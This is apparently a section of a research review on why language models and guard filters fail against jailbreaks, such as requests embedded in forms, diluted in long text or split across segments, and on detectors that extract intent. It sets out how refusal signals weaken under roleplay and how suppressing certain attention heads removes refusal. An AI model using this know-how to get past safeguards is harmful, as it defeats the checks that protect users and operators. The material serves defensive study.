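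In diffusion language models, the signal during the answer seems to track harm, not just a refusal that the model is about to write. These models fill in many positions of an answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The classifier in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reads the activations at those positions and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful compliance and 0.008 for refusals of harmless requests. A classifier that detected refusal would have scored the refusals higher.

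However, the separation was incomplete. A tenth of the refusals of harmless requests scored above 0.917, so refusal seems to affect the score in some cases. Diffusion models also work differently from ordinary chat models, so the result is only supporting evidence for what Chua and colleagues found.

### Attention heads

Directions summarise a whole layer, but *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has a few dozen heads working in parallel. In the kitchen form, one head might carry the name of the cake from the title to the column headed "grams".

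Yin and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that combined a harmful request the model refused when it was stated plainly with a successful attack using the same request. They ran about 10,000 attack attempts, using methods such as optimised nonsense tokens and automated rewriting. This produced only 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

For every head in the early and middle layers, they then measured how much its output contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. They did this for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful attacks, and compared the distributions with an overlap coefficient:

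OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The functions p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of a head's scores for two kinds of prompt. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A head counted as sensitive to harm if the coefficient for harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. It counted as changed by the attacks if the coefficient for plain harmful requests and attacks was also below 0.5.

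In Llama 3, 80 of the 416 heads responded to harm and stayed stable under attack. Another 21 weakened under attack, and 17 strengthened. The figures for Llama 2 were 43, 20 and 19 out of 480. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened ones were in the middle layers.

The location of the two groups is more informative than their size, which depends on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves Llama 3 with only 7 weakened heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45. Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold across this range, but there is evidently no sharp boundary between kinds of head.

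They also traced each head's score back to the words of the prompt. The original request affected weakened and strengthened heads in much the same way. The difference came from the surrounding template, which lowered the early heads' scores by about one and a half standard deviations and raised the middle heads' scores by about the same amount.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the weakened heads matter to refusal or merely change alongside it. Suppressing these heads alone made the models answer plain harmful requests, with no attack text. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% on Llama 3 and 83.7% on Llama 2, compared with only 4.0% and 10.2% when the same number of randomly chosen heads were suppressed. Refusal can therefore fail this way, but the researchers note that real attacks may work in other ways.

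They conclude that attacks bypass a model's internal safety signals without erasing them. That is broadly right for the attacks they studied, but the signals did weaken considerably. When a successful attack replaced the plain request, the average strength of the refusal-related activations in the middle and later layers fell by about 44% on Llama 2 and 28% on Llama 3.

The persistent signal also differs somewhat from the harmfulness signal of Zhao and colleagues. Yin and colleagues traced a refusal direction that they had measured at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations reflect refusal more than harm. The persistent signal could therefore be a leftover tendency to refuse. The difference may not matter much to a defender as long as the signal separates attacks from harmless prompts, but it does matter for deciding whether recognition or refusal has failed.

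Because the middle heads respond to the template's own words, this mechanism may not apply to host texts. Jailbreak templates often contain language about having no rules, and a head could respond to that language whatever the request. The kitchen form contains no such language, and it has no obvious way to suppress the early heads either. If the assistant fills in the form, the cause may well be something else.

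### Roleplay with the request left visible

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, August 2026) allows a more careful comparison of the two explanations. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. In the bakery, this would mean comparing "Give me the recipe of the house cake" with a request for a recipe that the bakery prints on its leaflets. Matching removes much of the difference in style that can distort a direction. No one independently checked the harmless requests, but removing two pairs known to be defective changed the later intervention results by less than one percentage point.

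They placed both members of each pair inside the same roleplay text and measured how much of the difference between them survived:

s = (d · r) / |r|²

The vector r is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and d is the same difference with roleplay. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. In the earlier example, r was (3, 4). If roleplay shrinks the difference to (0.6, 0.3), the score is (1.8 + 1.2) / 25 = 0.12.

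The four roleplay texts reduced refusal rates from between 41% and 99%, depending on the model and benchmark, to between 0% and about 10%. When roleplay had reversed a refusal, the scores in the late layers were 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. The models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests at the request itself, but very little of that difference remained where the answer begins.

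This pattern supports the failed-refusal explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues also measured failed attacks, which HARC and the work on attention heads did not. When the model refused despite the roleplay, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. This is higher than for successful attacks, as one would expect if the signal there contributes to refusal, but still far below 1. Most of the weakening therefore occurs whether or not the attack works. Without the failed attacks, researchers would probably have concluded that all of the weakening helped cause the successes.

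Changing the activations at the start of the answer could restore refusal, in some settings for every request in the group, so these activations influence the outcome. But this first test used the same requests to find the settings and to measure their effect. In later tests with separate requests, one set of edits raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 34 percentage points on Llama and 87 on Gemma. The edits seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, without repairing their ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

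For most of the models, the plain prompts included a short system message (standing instructions from the developer) and the roleplay prompts did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roleplay. Gemma's prompts had no system message in either condition because Gemma doesn't accept them. It showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

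Chowdhury and colleagues also split the roleplay texts into pieces and tested every combination. Two of the pieces had larger effects together than alone. Adding one when the other was already present raised the rate of harmful answers by 38 or 54 percentage points, depending on which was there first. Assessing a suspicious document piece by piece is likely to miss such effects. A form's title, headings and blank cells may interact in the same way, although, unlike roleplay instructions, they also carry the request itself.

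### From jailbreak templates to ordinary forms

There is good evidence for failed refusal when a persona, a fixed template or a roleplay surrounds an intact request. Recognition is also easiest in these cases, because the model reads the harmful sentence as it stands. An embedded template removes that sentence. The closest evidence for this case comes from persuasive rewording, semantic rewriting and the code attack, which all show some failure of recognition at the prompt. Failed recognition is therefore the more likely explanation for the kitchen form, at least until the assistant starts to write. But only the code attack carries the request in an ordinary structure, and none of these studies measured a form, a table or a half-finished document.

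Chen and colleagues found that harmful coding requests written as specifications moved the models' activations towards those typical of writing code. In engineering documents, the apparent task may therefore also compete with refusal, even when the model detects the harm. Both effects could occur together, since a form could weaken the harmfulness signal and the model's tendency to complete the form could override what remains.

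Another reason for caution is that most of the detailed measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Yin and colleagues repeated their analysis on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found a similar division between early and middle heads, but they had only 40 successful pairs. A larger model may be better at working out that a cake's name and a column of weights make up a recipe, which would strengthen recognition, but it may also be better at completing the form. The studies of small models don't show which effect would be stronger.

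Selecting only successful attacks also makes the results harder to interpret. On Llama 3, Yin and colleagues kept fewer than 2% of the attempts, and these may be unusual in ways unrelated to how attacks normally work. The roleplay study shows how much including failed attacks can change the conclusions, and comparable data for code and forms would be valuable.

Forms also pose a measurement problem that none of these methods solves. Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's message, and Chowdhury and colleagues read it across the tokens of the request. In the kitchen form, the message might end with "please complete the table", and no specific tokens state the request, which is implied by the title and headings together. A low score at the end of the message could mean that the model has not recognised the request, or that the signal is at another token,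 perhaps in the blank cell under "butter". An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving a model two forms that differ only in the cake, one for the house cake and one for a cake whose recipe is public, and comparing the activations at every token.

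## Why filters that judge intent miss embedded requests

A guard model that screens the bakery's incoming messages is itself a language model, often a small one, so it can fail to recognise the kitchen form for the same reasons the assistant can. It also has to give a single verdict on the whole message, which can cause it to miss a harmful request inside.

### From text to verdict

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters. It judges a prompt in four steps.

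1. The guard receives the prompt together with a list of labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the names of 14 kinds of harm.
2. It processes the labels and the prompt together and gives every label a raw score.
3. It converts the raw scores into probabilities. "Safe" and "unsafe" compete, so their probabilities add up to 1, while each kind of harm gets a separate probability.
4. It chooses the likelier of "safe" and "unsafe", and marks every kind of harm with a probability of at least 0.5. If it marks any, the final verdict is "unsafe", even if "safe" was the likelier label.

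With raw scores a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", the conversion in the third step is

P(unsafe) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Raw scores of 2 for "harmful" and 1 for "safe" give a 0.73 probability of harm, so the guard flags the prompt. If harmless text around the request lowers the harmful score to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.38 and the prompt passes. The guard may still have detected some harm, but not enough to flag the prompt.

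The rule in the fourth step flags a prompt after a single alarm, which catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The rule raised the score from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of unmistakably harmful prompts but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on a set with more borderline prompts. The average over five tests rose by only 0.7 points.

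A guard can read only a limited amount of text at once. A developer may therefore have to split a long document into segments and score each one, and how the developer combines the scores matters a great deal.

### Dilution

Suppose a customer sends the bakery a long catalogue with a plain request for the recipe somewhere in it. The filter splits the catalogue into 20 segments. Nineteen of them score 0.02 and the one with the request scores 0.90. The mean is

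(19 × 0.02 + 0.90) / 20 = 0.064

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that uses the mean lets the catalogue through. A filter that uses the maximum, 0.90, stops it.

A guard that reads the whole catalogue in one pass gives verdicts somewhat like those such a mean would produce, though it doesn't calculate one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models, counting two twice because they have a strict and a loose setting. They took harmful and harmless passages from existing safety tests, placed each inside harmless Wikipedia text, and varied the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. On average, the guards flagged 76% of the texts with a harmful passage at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed.

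GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection rate fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero. Part of WildGuard's drop was a formatting failure, because about 40% of its outputs at the longest setting contained no readable verdict and counted as errors.

Longer texts might be harder to judge regardless of content, so Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. This increased the length as before without diluting the harm. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 percentage points compared with 51 in the main test. Length therefore has some effect, but dilution seems to have a larger one. The control may exaggerate the difference, since a guard that misses one copy of the passage can still detect another.

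They also examined attention in six of the guards. Attention weights determine how much each part of the text contributes at a given point, in this case when the guard gives its verdict. Between the shortest and the longest texts, the weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also narrowed. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%, so the guards could evidently recognise many of the passages they had missed.

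The six guards' detection rates also fell when the surrounding material wasn't encyclopaedia text. The average fell from 84% to 49% with source code and from 69% to 27% with chat conversations. Chu and colleagues similarly found that mixing their harmful passages with longer harmless text lowered the detection rates of four external filters by at least 25 percentage points.

### The price of using the maximum

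The more effective of the two remedies in *LongGuard* is to split the text into segments of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if the guard flags any segment. With segment size adjusted to the text's length, this raised the six guards' average F1 score on the main benchmark from 65 to 82. The gain was largest for the longest texts, from 40 to 79. Two guards that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing on average across five benchmarks.

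Each extra segment is another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-segment documents that it flags is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

If a guard wrongly flags 1% of segments, and its errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a 32,000-word document split into 125 segments of 256 words. To keep false alarms at 1% for documents of just 20 segments, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of segments. The developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging, so the guard would miss more attacks.

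Assuming that errors are independent gives the worst case here, because real errors tend to cluster. A guard that wrongly flags "beat the eggs" on one page of a cookbook will probably do so on the next page too. A document with two false alarms still counts as one wrongly flagged document, so the true false alarm rate for documents of 20 segments would be between 1% and 18.2%.

Splitting improved the overall balance between false alarms and missed harmful passages on this benchmark, as measured by F1. However, a large share of the benchmark's texts contain harmful passages, while nearly all the documents a bakery receives are harmless. False alarms therefore matter much more for a bakery than the F1 score reflects.

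The maximum also works only if at least one segment looks harmful by itself. The passages in *LongGuard* were intact, like the plain request in the catalogue. In a long kitchen form, the cake's name might be on the first page and the columns for ingredients and weights on the third. If these end up in different segments and each segment scores 0.02, both the mean and the maximum are 0.02. Splitting counteracts the effect of surrounding text, but when a request is spread out, it can separate the parts that a reader would need to see together.

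### Documents added to a question

A small amount of harmless text can change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common technique in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. The paper tested five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, instructed to act as guards.

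The researchers gave each guard 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia. They then counted flips, the cases in which the guard's two verdicts differed. A robust guard would have no flips, because the passages don't make a harmful question less harmful.

Verdicts flipped in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard, with an average of 10.9%. On average, in 72% of the flips the guard passed a question it had previously flagged. The share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its flips were from flagging a question to passing it. Guards that judged answers instead of questions flipped in 8.4% of cases on average.

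The results for harmless questions help to explain why. She et al. used 1,569 questions that look harmful but aren't, such as those in tests for excessive refusal. Verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but only a third of the flips created a false alarm, while the rest corrected one. Encyclopaedia text seems to push guards towards "safe" whatever the question is, much as a higher threshold for flagging would. Overall accuracy on a mixture of harmful and harmless questions could hide this shift, because the gains on harmless questions would partly offset the losses on harmful ones.

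One document caused most of the flips, and using ten added few more for most guards. Two differences between the tests could explain why *LongGuard* found a steady decline instead. Ten Wikipedia passages come to perhaps a few thousand words, well short of 32,000. The RAG prompts also labelled the question as a question, whereas nothing marked the harmful passage in *LongGuard*. The presence of a document may have a one-time effect on a guard's verdict, and longer surrounding text may separately make an unmarked passage harder to detect.

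Two simple fixes did little. More reasoning before the verdict lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate on questions by only about half a percentage point, and the smaller GPT-oss model often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved documents and judge only the user's question reduced flips for three of the five guards, but in four of the five, a larger share of the flips were for the worse.

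Such an instruction would be even less useful against the kitchen form, where the document itself contains the request.

### Misleading vocabulary

Zaratiana and colleagues also read through a selection of GLiGuard's errors. They found several kinds of harmful prompt that the guard had passed as safe:

- requests inside long fictional stories or roleplay, where the length of the narrative appeared to dilute the signal of harm;
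- harm that the prompt implied without using any obviously harmful word;
- requests for persuasive misinformation in the form of ordinary writing tasks;
- messages that were harmful only in light of an earlier conversation, which the guard doesn't see.

The false alarms had almost the opposite cause. GLiGuard flagged a question about whether one can "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, and a question about family gatherings as hate. It also flagged a harmless marketing prompt that began by telling the model to ignore previous instructions, a phrase common in jailbreaks.

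The guard therefore seems to rely heavily on vocabulary. This makes embedded requests harder to detect, because a form can convey a request through its layout while using only ordinary words. Lowering the threshold wouldn't necessarily help, since harmless prompts with alarming words would cross it before the form did. Zaratiana and colleagues, who work for the company that built the guard, identify kinds of error but give examples without counts, so their analysis can't show how common each kind is.

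A filter can also judge the task correctly and still miss the harm. Chu and colleagues define a harmless task as one whose purpose breaks no rule when the user's material is set aside. By that definition, "translate this page" and "complete this form" are harmless whatever the page or form contains. A filter that looks only for a harmful purpose finds nothing to flag in either.

### When the text doesn't settle the intent

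These errors are failures of reading if a more careful reader of the same text would have reached the right verdict. In other cases, the same words could come from a harmless user or a harmful one, and even a careful reader couldn't tell which from the text.

Suppose a thousand customers ask the bakery's assistant which ingredients of the house cake contain nuts. Of these, 995 are worried about allergies and five are competitors trying to work out the recipe one ingredient at a time. The probability of harmful intent given this question is

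h(t) = P(harmful intent | t) = 5 / 1,000 = 0.005

where t is the text of the question. A filter that sees only t receives the same input a thousand times. It can flag the question and wrong 995 honest customers, or pass it and miss five competitors. No amount of training reduces the number of errors below five. More generally, the lowest possible error rate on a text t is the smaller of h(t) and 1 − h(t). Only further information, such as the customer's other messages, can improve on that.

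Nobody can count all the intents that could explain a task. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) defines the probability of harmful intent given a task relative to a chosen assessor, such as a human annotator or a safety classifier, rather than as an objective truth. Two assessors can therefore give different values for the same text without either having misread it.

This suggests a way to sort the prompts a filter misses. Someone who builds or tests filters could show the full text of each prompt to several careful people and give them plenty of time to judge it. If they agree that it is a harmful request, the filter misread it. If they disagree, or agree that they can't tell, the prompt is ambiguous. The filter misread the blank form with the cake's name in the title, because anyone who thinks about the finished form can see that it would contain the recipe.

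Benchmarks don't usually separate these groups, so their miss rates include some of both. Zaratiana and colleagues found that a substantial part of GLiGuard's apparent errors came from debatable labels. One dataset labelled "Yes, that is the one" unsafe because its annotators had seen the rest of the conversation. A question about how to "wipe out the competition" was also labelled unsafe. Other harmful-sounding prompts were labelled safe, such as a request to find a hit man. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a general model that had been given a short instruction to act as a filter. Prompts resembling ordinary questions usually passed it more often than those with obvious signs of an attack. People surveyed for the same paper disagreed about whether models should answer ambiguous everyday requests.

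Intent doesn't always matter, however. An employee who has lost the recipe and sends the kitchen form to the public website means no harm, but the assistant should still decline. For secrets like this, it is more useful to check whether the answer would reveal the recipe, which a classifier can do directly by reading the answer. Intent extraction can help with misreading because it makes the request explicit, but it can't identify a motive that the text doesn't reveal. The hardest cases are those where harmless users have a good reason to want an answer that a harmful user could misuse, as with the question about nuts.

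### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use, and this limits what a flag can tell a developer. Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful, r the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches and f its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are correct is

P(harmful | flag) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million prompts, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of about 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

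The developer would have to lower the false alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000, for half of the flags to be correct. Catching more attacks would make little difference, because even if the filter caught every harmful prompt, only 9% of its flags would be correct at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after the filter flags a prompt. If the assistant only asks the customer to rephrase, the harm is small, because this affects only one harmless prompt in a thousand. If each flag closes an account, about eleven innocent customers would lose their accounts for every guilty one, assuming that each prompt comes from a different customer.

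A second check on flagged prompts can greatly reduce false flags. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and ten false ones remain, so 89% are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two checks that react to the same alarming words would do much worse. The second check also can't catch an embedded request that the first one missed.

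### Attacks against a whole pipeline

There is also evidence that filters work better than these weaknesses suggest. Studies of jailbreaks often test a model without the filters it would have in a real product. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters, except that GradSafe could check only prompts.

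Nearly all of the ten attacks could be detected by at least one filter. The strongest filters, PromptGuard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, usually let through fewer than 5% of attack prompts. Attack success rates measured on models without filters therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve against a product with good filters.

Some of this success came with many false alarms. Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics and tested the filters on both sets with no attack applied. The first two columns of figures below show the results. The last two show how the filters handled an attack on GPT-4o that turns requests into code-completion tasks and encodes them.

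| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | False alarm rate | Code attack: prompts caught | Code attack: passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39% | 13% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 2% |

PromptGuard flagged every prompt, including all the harmless ones, so its perfect scores on plain harmful requests and the code attack don't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result for o3 is more impressive, but it flagged one harmless prompt in seven, took about seven seconds per sample and cost nearly one US cent per sample.

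Llama Guard had the best balance on plain requests but caught only 39% of the code prompts. GradSafe caught 97% of the plain requests and none of the code prompts. InjecGuard did better on the code prompts than on the plain requests, probably because it reacts more to signs of an attack than to the harmful subject. These contrasts are fairly direct evidence that a filter can recognise a request in plain words and miss it inside code. But the attack also encodes the request, which could explain much of the drop in detection, and a readable request in a program might be easier to catch.

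The last column overstates the danger in one respect, because it counts every prompt that got past the filter, including those that GPT-4o then refused or answered harmlessly. For the OpenAI filter and Llama Guard, the column's figures are much lower than the share of prompts missed at the first check, because both filters caught many of GPT-4o's answers.

Nearly every attack is detected by at least one of the six filters, but blocking every prompt that any of them flags would also block many harmless prompts. This is the maximum rule again, applied to filters instead of segments. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together flag about 36% of the harmless prompts if their errors were independent, and at least 14% however much their errors overlapped.

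These false alarm rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the harmless prompts were chosen to cover sensitive topics. If the same rates held for ordinary traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000, only about one in 600 of Llama Guard's flags would be correct.

The choice of attacks also favours the filters. Developers built most of these attacks to overcome a model's refusal training, not to get past a separate filter, and many of the prompts look suspicious even to a casual reader. Xin and colleagues found that attacks that disguised the request's meaning more carefully got past some filters more often, although PromptGuard and o3 still caught them. One of these attacks, ReNeLLM, rewrites a request and nests it in a half-finished program, table or text, which makes it the closest of the ten to the kitchen form. On GPT-4o, Llama Guard caught 90% of its prompts and OpenAI's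 moderation API caught 29%. The results combine all three kinds of host text, so they don't show how well the filters detect a request in a table. The harmless prompts were mostly questions and writing tasks, so the false alarm rates are also weak evidence of how often the filters would wrongly flag a harmless form.

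## Detectors that extract the request before judging it

The kitchen form is an implicit request for the cake recipe, but the request doesn't appear in any sentence. Intent extraction writes it out as one. This should be possible in principle, since GPT-4o usually picked the right request for Kim and colleagues' embedded prompts when it had a list to choose from.

### From form to verdict

Most systems of this kind have four steps, which would work as follows on the form.

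1. The extractor finds the parts that carry the request, which are the cake's name in the title and the columns for ingredients and weights.
2. It restates the request in plain words: "The user wants the ingredients and weights of the house cake."
3. A judge, which can be a guard model or the assistant itself, decides whether to allow that sentence.
4. The system combines this verdict with its verdicts on anything else the customer asked for, such as converting grams to ounces.

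The extractor has to describe what the finished form would contain. If it describes only the task, as in "The user wants help filling in a kitchen form," the restatement is accurate but any judge would allow it. The judge must also be given the bakery's instruction never to reveal this recipe, because a general guard model would not flag a cake recipe.

### Finding the request

RePD, developed by Wang and colleagues in 2024, uses a database of known jailbreak templates. When a prompt arrives, RePD finds the most similar template, inserts a random question into it and shows the model a worked example of extracting that question. The model must then extract the question from the user's prompt in the same way and state it before answering it. In a second version, RePD-M, one model extracts the question and another answers it.

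Extraction works well on a fixed template, T(q) = a + q + b, because removing the surrounding text, a and b, leaves the request, q. The kitchen form has no surrounding text to remove because its title and headings are the request. A database of jailbreaks is also unlikely to contain anything like an ordinary form, so a worked example taken from it would probably be a poor guide.

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no database and asks the protected model itself to state the user's core goal in one concise sentence. Nothing in the instruction suggests that the prompt might be harmful, which should reduce unnecessary refusals. The system also instructs the model to ignore background stories, examples and formatting tricks. That makes sense for a jailbreak hidden in fiction, but a form's layout carries part of the request, so an extractor that ignores the layout could fail to recover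 the request.

If a prompt is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it into segments, extracts the intents from each segment on its own and puts them in one list. It never combines intents from different segments, so it can miss a request spread over two of them, as can a guard that scores segments separately. Chen and colleagues found that splitting helped against an attack that nests the request in several layers of fiction. But that attack still states the request in one place, so the result doesn't show that SAID can reassemble a request from several segments.

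SENTINEL, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, describe, waits until the model has begun to answer. It relies on the answer resembling the part of the prompt that asked for it. SENTINEL cuts the prompt and the answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and represents each window by the average of the model's final-layer activations. It then looks for weights that make this expression as small as possible:

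pᵀAq − α(pᵀBp + qᵀCq)

Here p and q are the weights on the prompt windows and answer windows, and each set adds up to 1. A holds the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, B those between windows within the prompt, and C those between windows within the answer. The first term favours prompt windows that are close to the answer. The part in brackets spreads the weight over windows that differ from one another, and α, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how strongly it does so.

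Suppose the assistant has started to write amounts of flour and butter, which form a single answer window. The squared distance from this window is 0.4 for the form's column headings, 0.5 for the title, which names the cake, and 1.6 for a notice about washing hands. The first term alone would put all the weight on the headings and miss the cake's name. If the title and headings are at a squared distance of 1 from each other, the full expression gives the headings a weight of 0.6, the title 0.4 and the notice 0. SENTINEL can therefore, at least in principle, pick out a request that is split between two places.

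Each token then gets the average score of the windows that cover it. SENTINEL removes low-scoring tokens from the prompt and answer at five different cut-offs, so each "restatement" is a string of leftover words rather than a sentence. It runs the two versions that differ most through the model and measures the model's activations along the refusal direction. If the average score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, SENTINEL stops the answer.

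In the published set-up, SENTINEL repeats this check every ten tokens, up to ten times, so it covers only the first hundred tokens of an answer. If an assistant begins by copying out a long form heading, the last check might happen before it writes the first weight.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes INTENT-FT, a method that trains the protected model to extract the request itself. A teacher model received 100 jailbreak prompts, each with the plain request behind it. For each prompt, it wrote an explanation of how the prompt leads to that request, followed by a safe answer. Yeo and colleagues added 500 harmless prompts with explanations in the same format and fine-tuned the protected model on the whole set. When the model is in use, a marker at the end of every prompt makes it state the intent before answering. The explanations for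 harmless prompts don't label the request as safe, because a model that learned to write such labels might sometimes mislabel a harmless request and refuse it.

### Judging the restatement

SAID tests each extracted intent by putting a short phrase in front of it, such as "Can I", and checking whether the model's reply contains a stock refusal. If any intent draws a refusal, SAID refuses the whole prompt:

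D = max(R(π + s₁), ..., R(π + sₖ))

The intents are s₁ to sₖ, π is the phrase, and R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. SAID blocks the prompt when D is 1. For each protected model, the developers choose the one of 50 candidate phrases that produces the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping answers to harmless ones useful. On the Guanaco model, phrases beginning "Could you explain" led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests than "Can I" did.

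Chen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a missed attack does more harm than a cautious refusal. The rule stops a customer from hiding the recipe among several harmless tasks. But each extra intent is another chance of a false alarm, which is also the drawback of flagging a document whenever one segment is flagged. Long documents, which SAID splits, will tend to produce the most intents.

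A less rigid option is to give the protected model a written warning and let it decide. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) places a separate analyst in front of the model. The analyst blocks prompts it classifies as clearly unsafe and otherwise adds a risk report above the user's text.

In the fast version, a guard model with four billion parameters labels the prompt once, and the report contains only a safety level and a list of risk categories. This version extracts almost nothing. In the slower version, the analyst is an agent, a model that can call tools repeatedly before it reaches a conclusion. Its tools pick out names and relationships, search for phrases common in jailbreaks and run other classifiers. Only the slower version could report that the finished kitchen form would contain a confidential recipe.

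### Results against attacks

Each group chose its own attacks, models and judge, so the rows below don't rank the systems.

| System | Protected models | Attacks without → with the defence | Harmless prompts | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePD | Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2, six sizes | 4–26% succeed with the defence | 1–6% false alarms | a worked example in each prompt |
| RePD-M | the same | 1–6% succeed with the defence | 0–2% false alarms | a second model |
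| SAID | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B, Guanaco 13B | average harm 1.6–4.3 → 1.0–1.3, on a scale of 1–5 | answer quality falls by 0.03–0.27 points out of 5 | 4–34% more time per token |
| SENTINEL | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | 4–90% → 0–7% succeed | 2–3% false alarms on ordinary prompts, 21–34% on harmless prompts that sound harmful | up to 1.5 seconds per check |
| INTENT-FT | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4.1-mini | 41–99% → 0–49% succeed | fewer wrong refusals on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini | fine-tuning, and a stated intent before each answer |
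| Safety Context Injection, fast | Qwen3-Thinking | 46–100% → 20–70% succeed | no rate given | about 28 tokens |
| Safety Context Injection, agent | Qwen3-Thinking | 46–100% → 1–54% succeed | no rate given | about 190–300 tokens, plus the agent's work |

Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Instruct, and both versions generally lowered attack success there too.

RePD's results don't include a comparable figure for undefended models, so the clearest comparison is with other defences. On the smallest Vicuna model, attacks succeeded 26% of the time with RePD and 6% with RePD-M, compared with 41% when the system paraphrased prompts and 92% when it only reminded the model to be responsible. The attacks included both embedding and encoding templates. The paper's introduction gives an average false alarm rate of 8.2%, but no model in its results exceeds 6%.

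SAID was tested against six attacks, including automated rewriting, nested fiction and manipulation of the markers that separate turns in a chat. It was weakest against nested fiction on Guanaco, where it reduced the average harm score from 4.54 to 1.94. Llama 2 had little room for improvement because it already averaged 1.55 without the defense.

One of the seven attacks in SENTINEL turns the request into a puzzle of fragments, which resembles a form more than most jailbreaks do. The attack succeeded in 12% to 17% of cases without a defence, and SENTINEL reduced this to between 2% and 5%. Chen and colleagues say the starting rate was low because the models often couldn't solve the puzzle.

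Newer models may be better at solving it. In tests of Safety Context Injection, the same kind of attack avoided a refusal from Qwen3-Thinking in 98% of cases on one benchmark. The fast report lowered this to 67%, and the agent lowered it to 1% or 15%, depending on which model ran the agent. This is the best evidence here that a detector can handle fragmented requests to a current type of model. But the agent also had a tool that searches for typical jailbreak phrases, so it may have recognised the attack without reconstructing the request.

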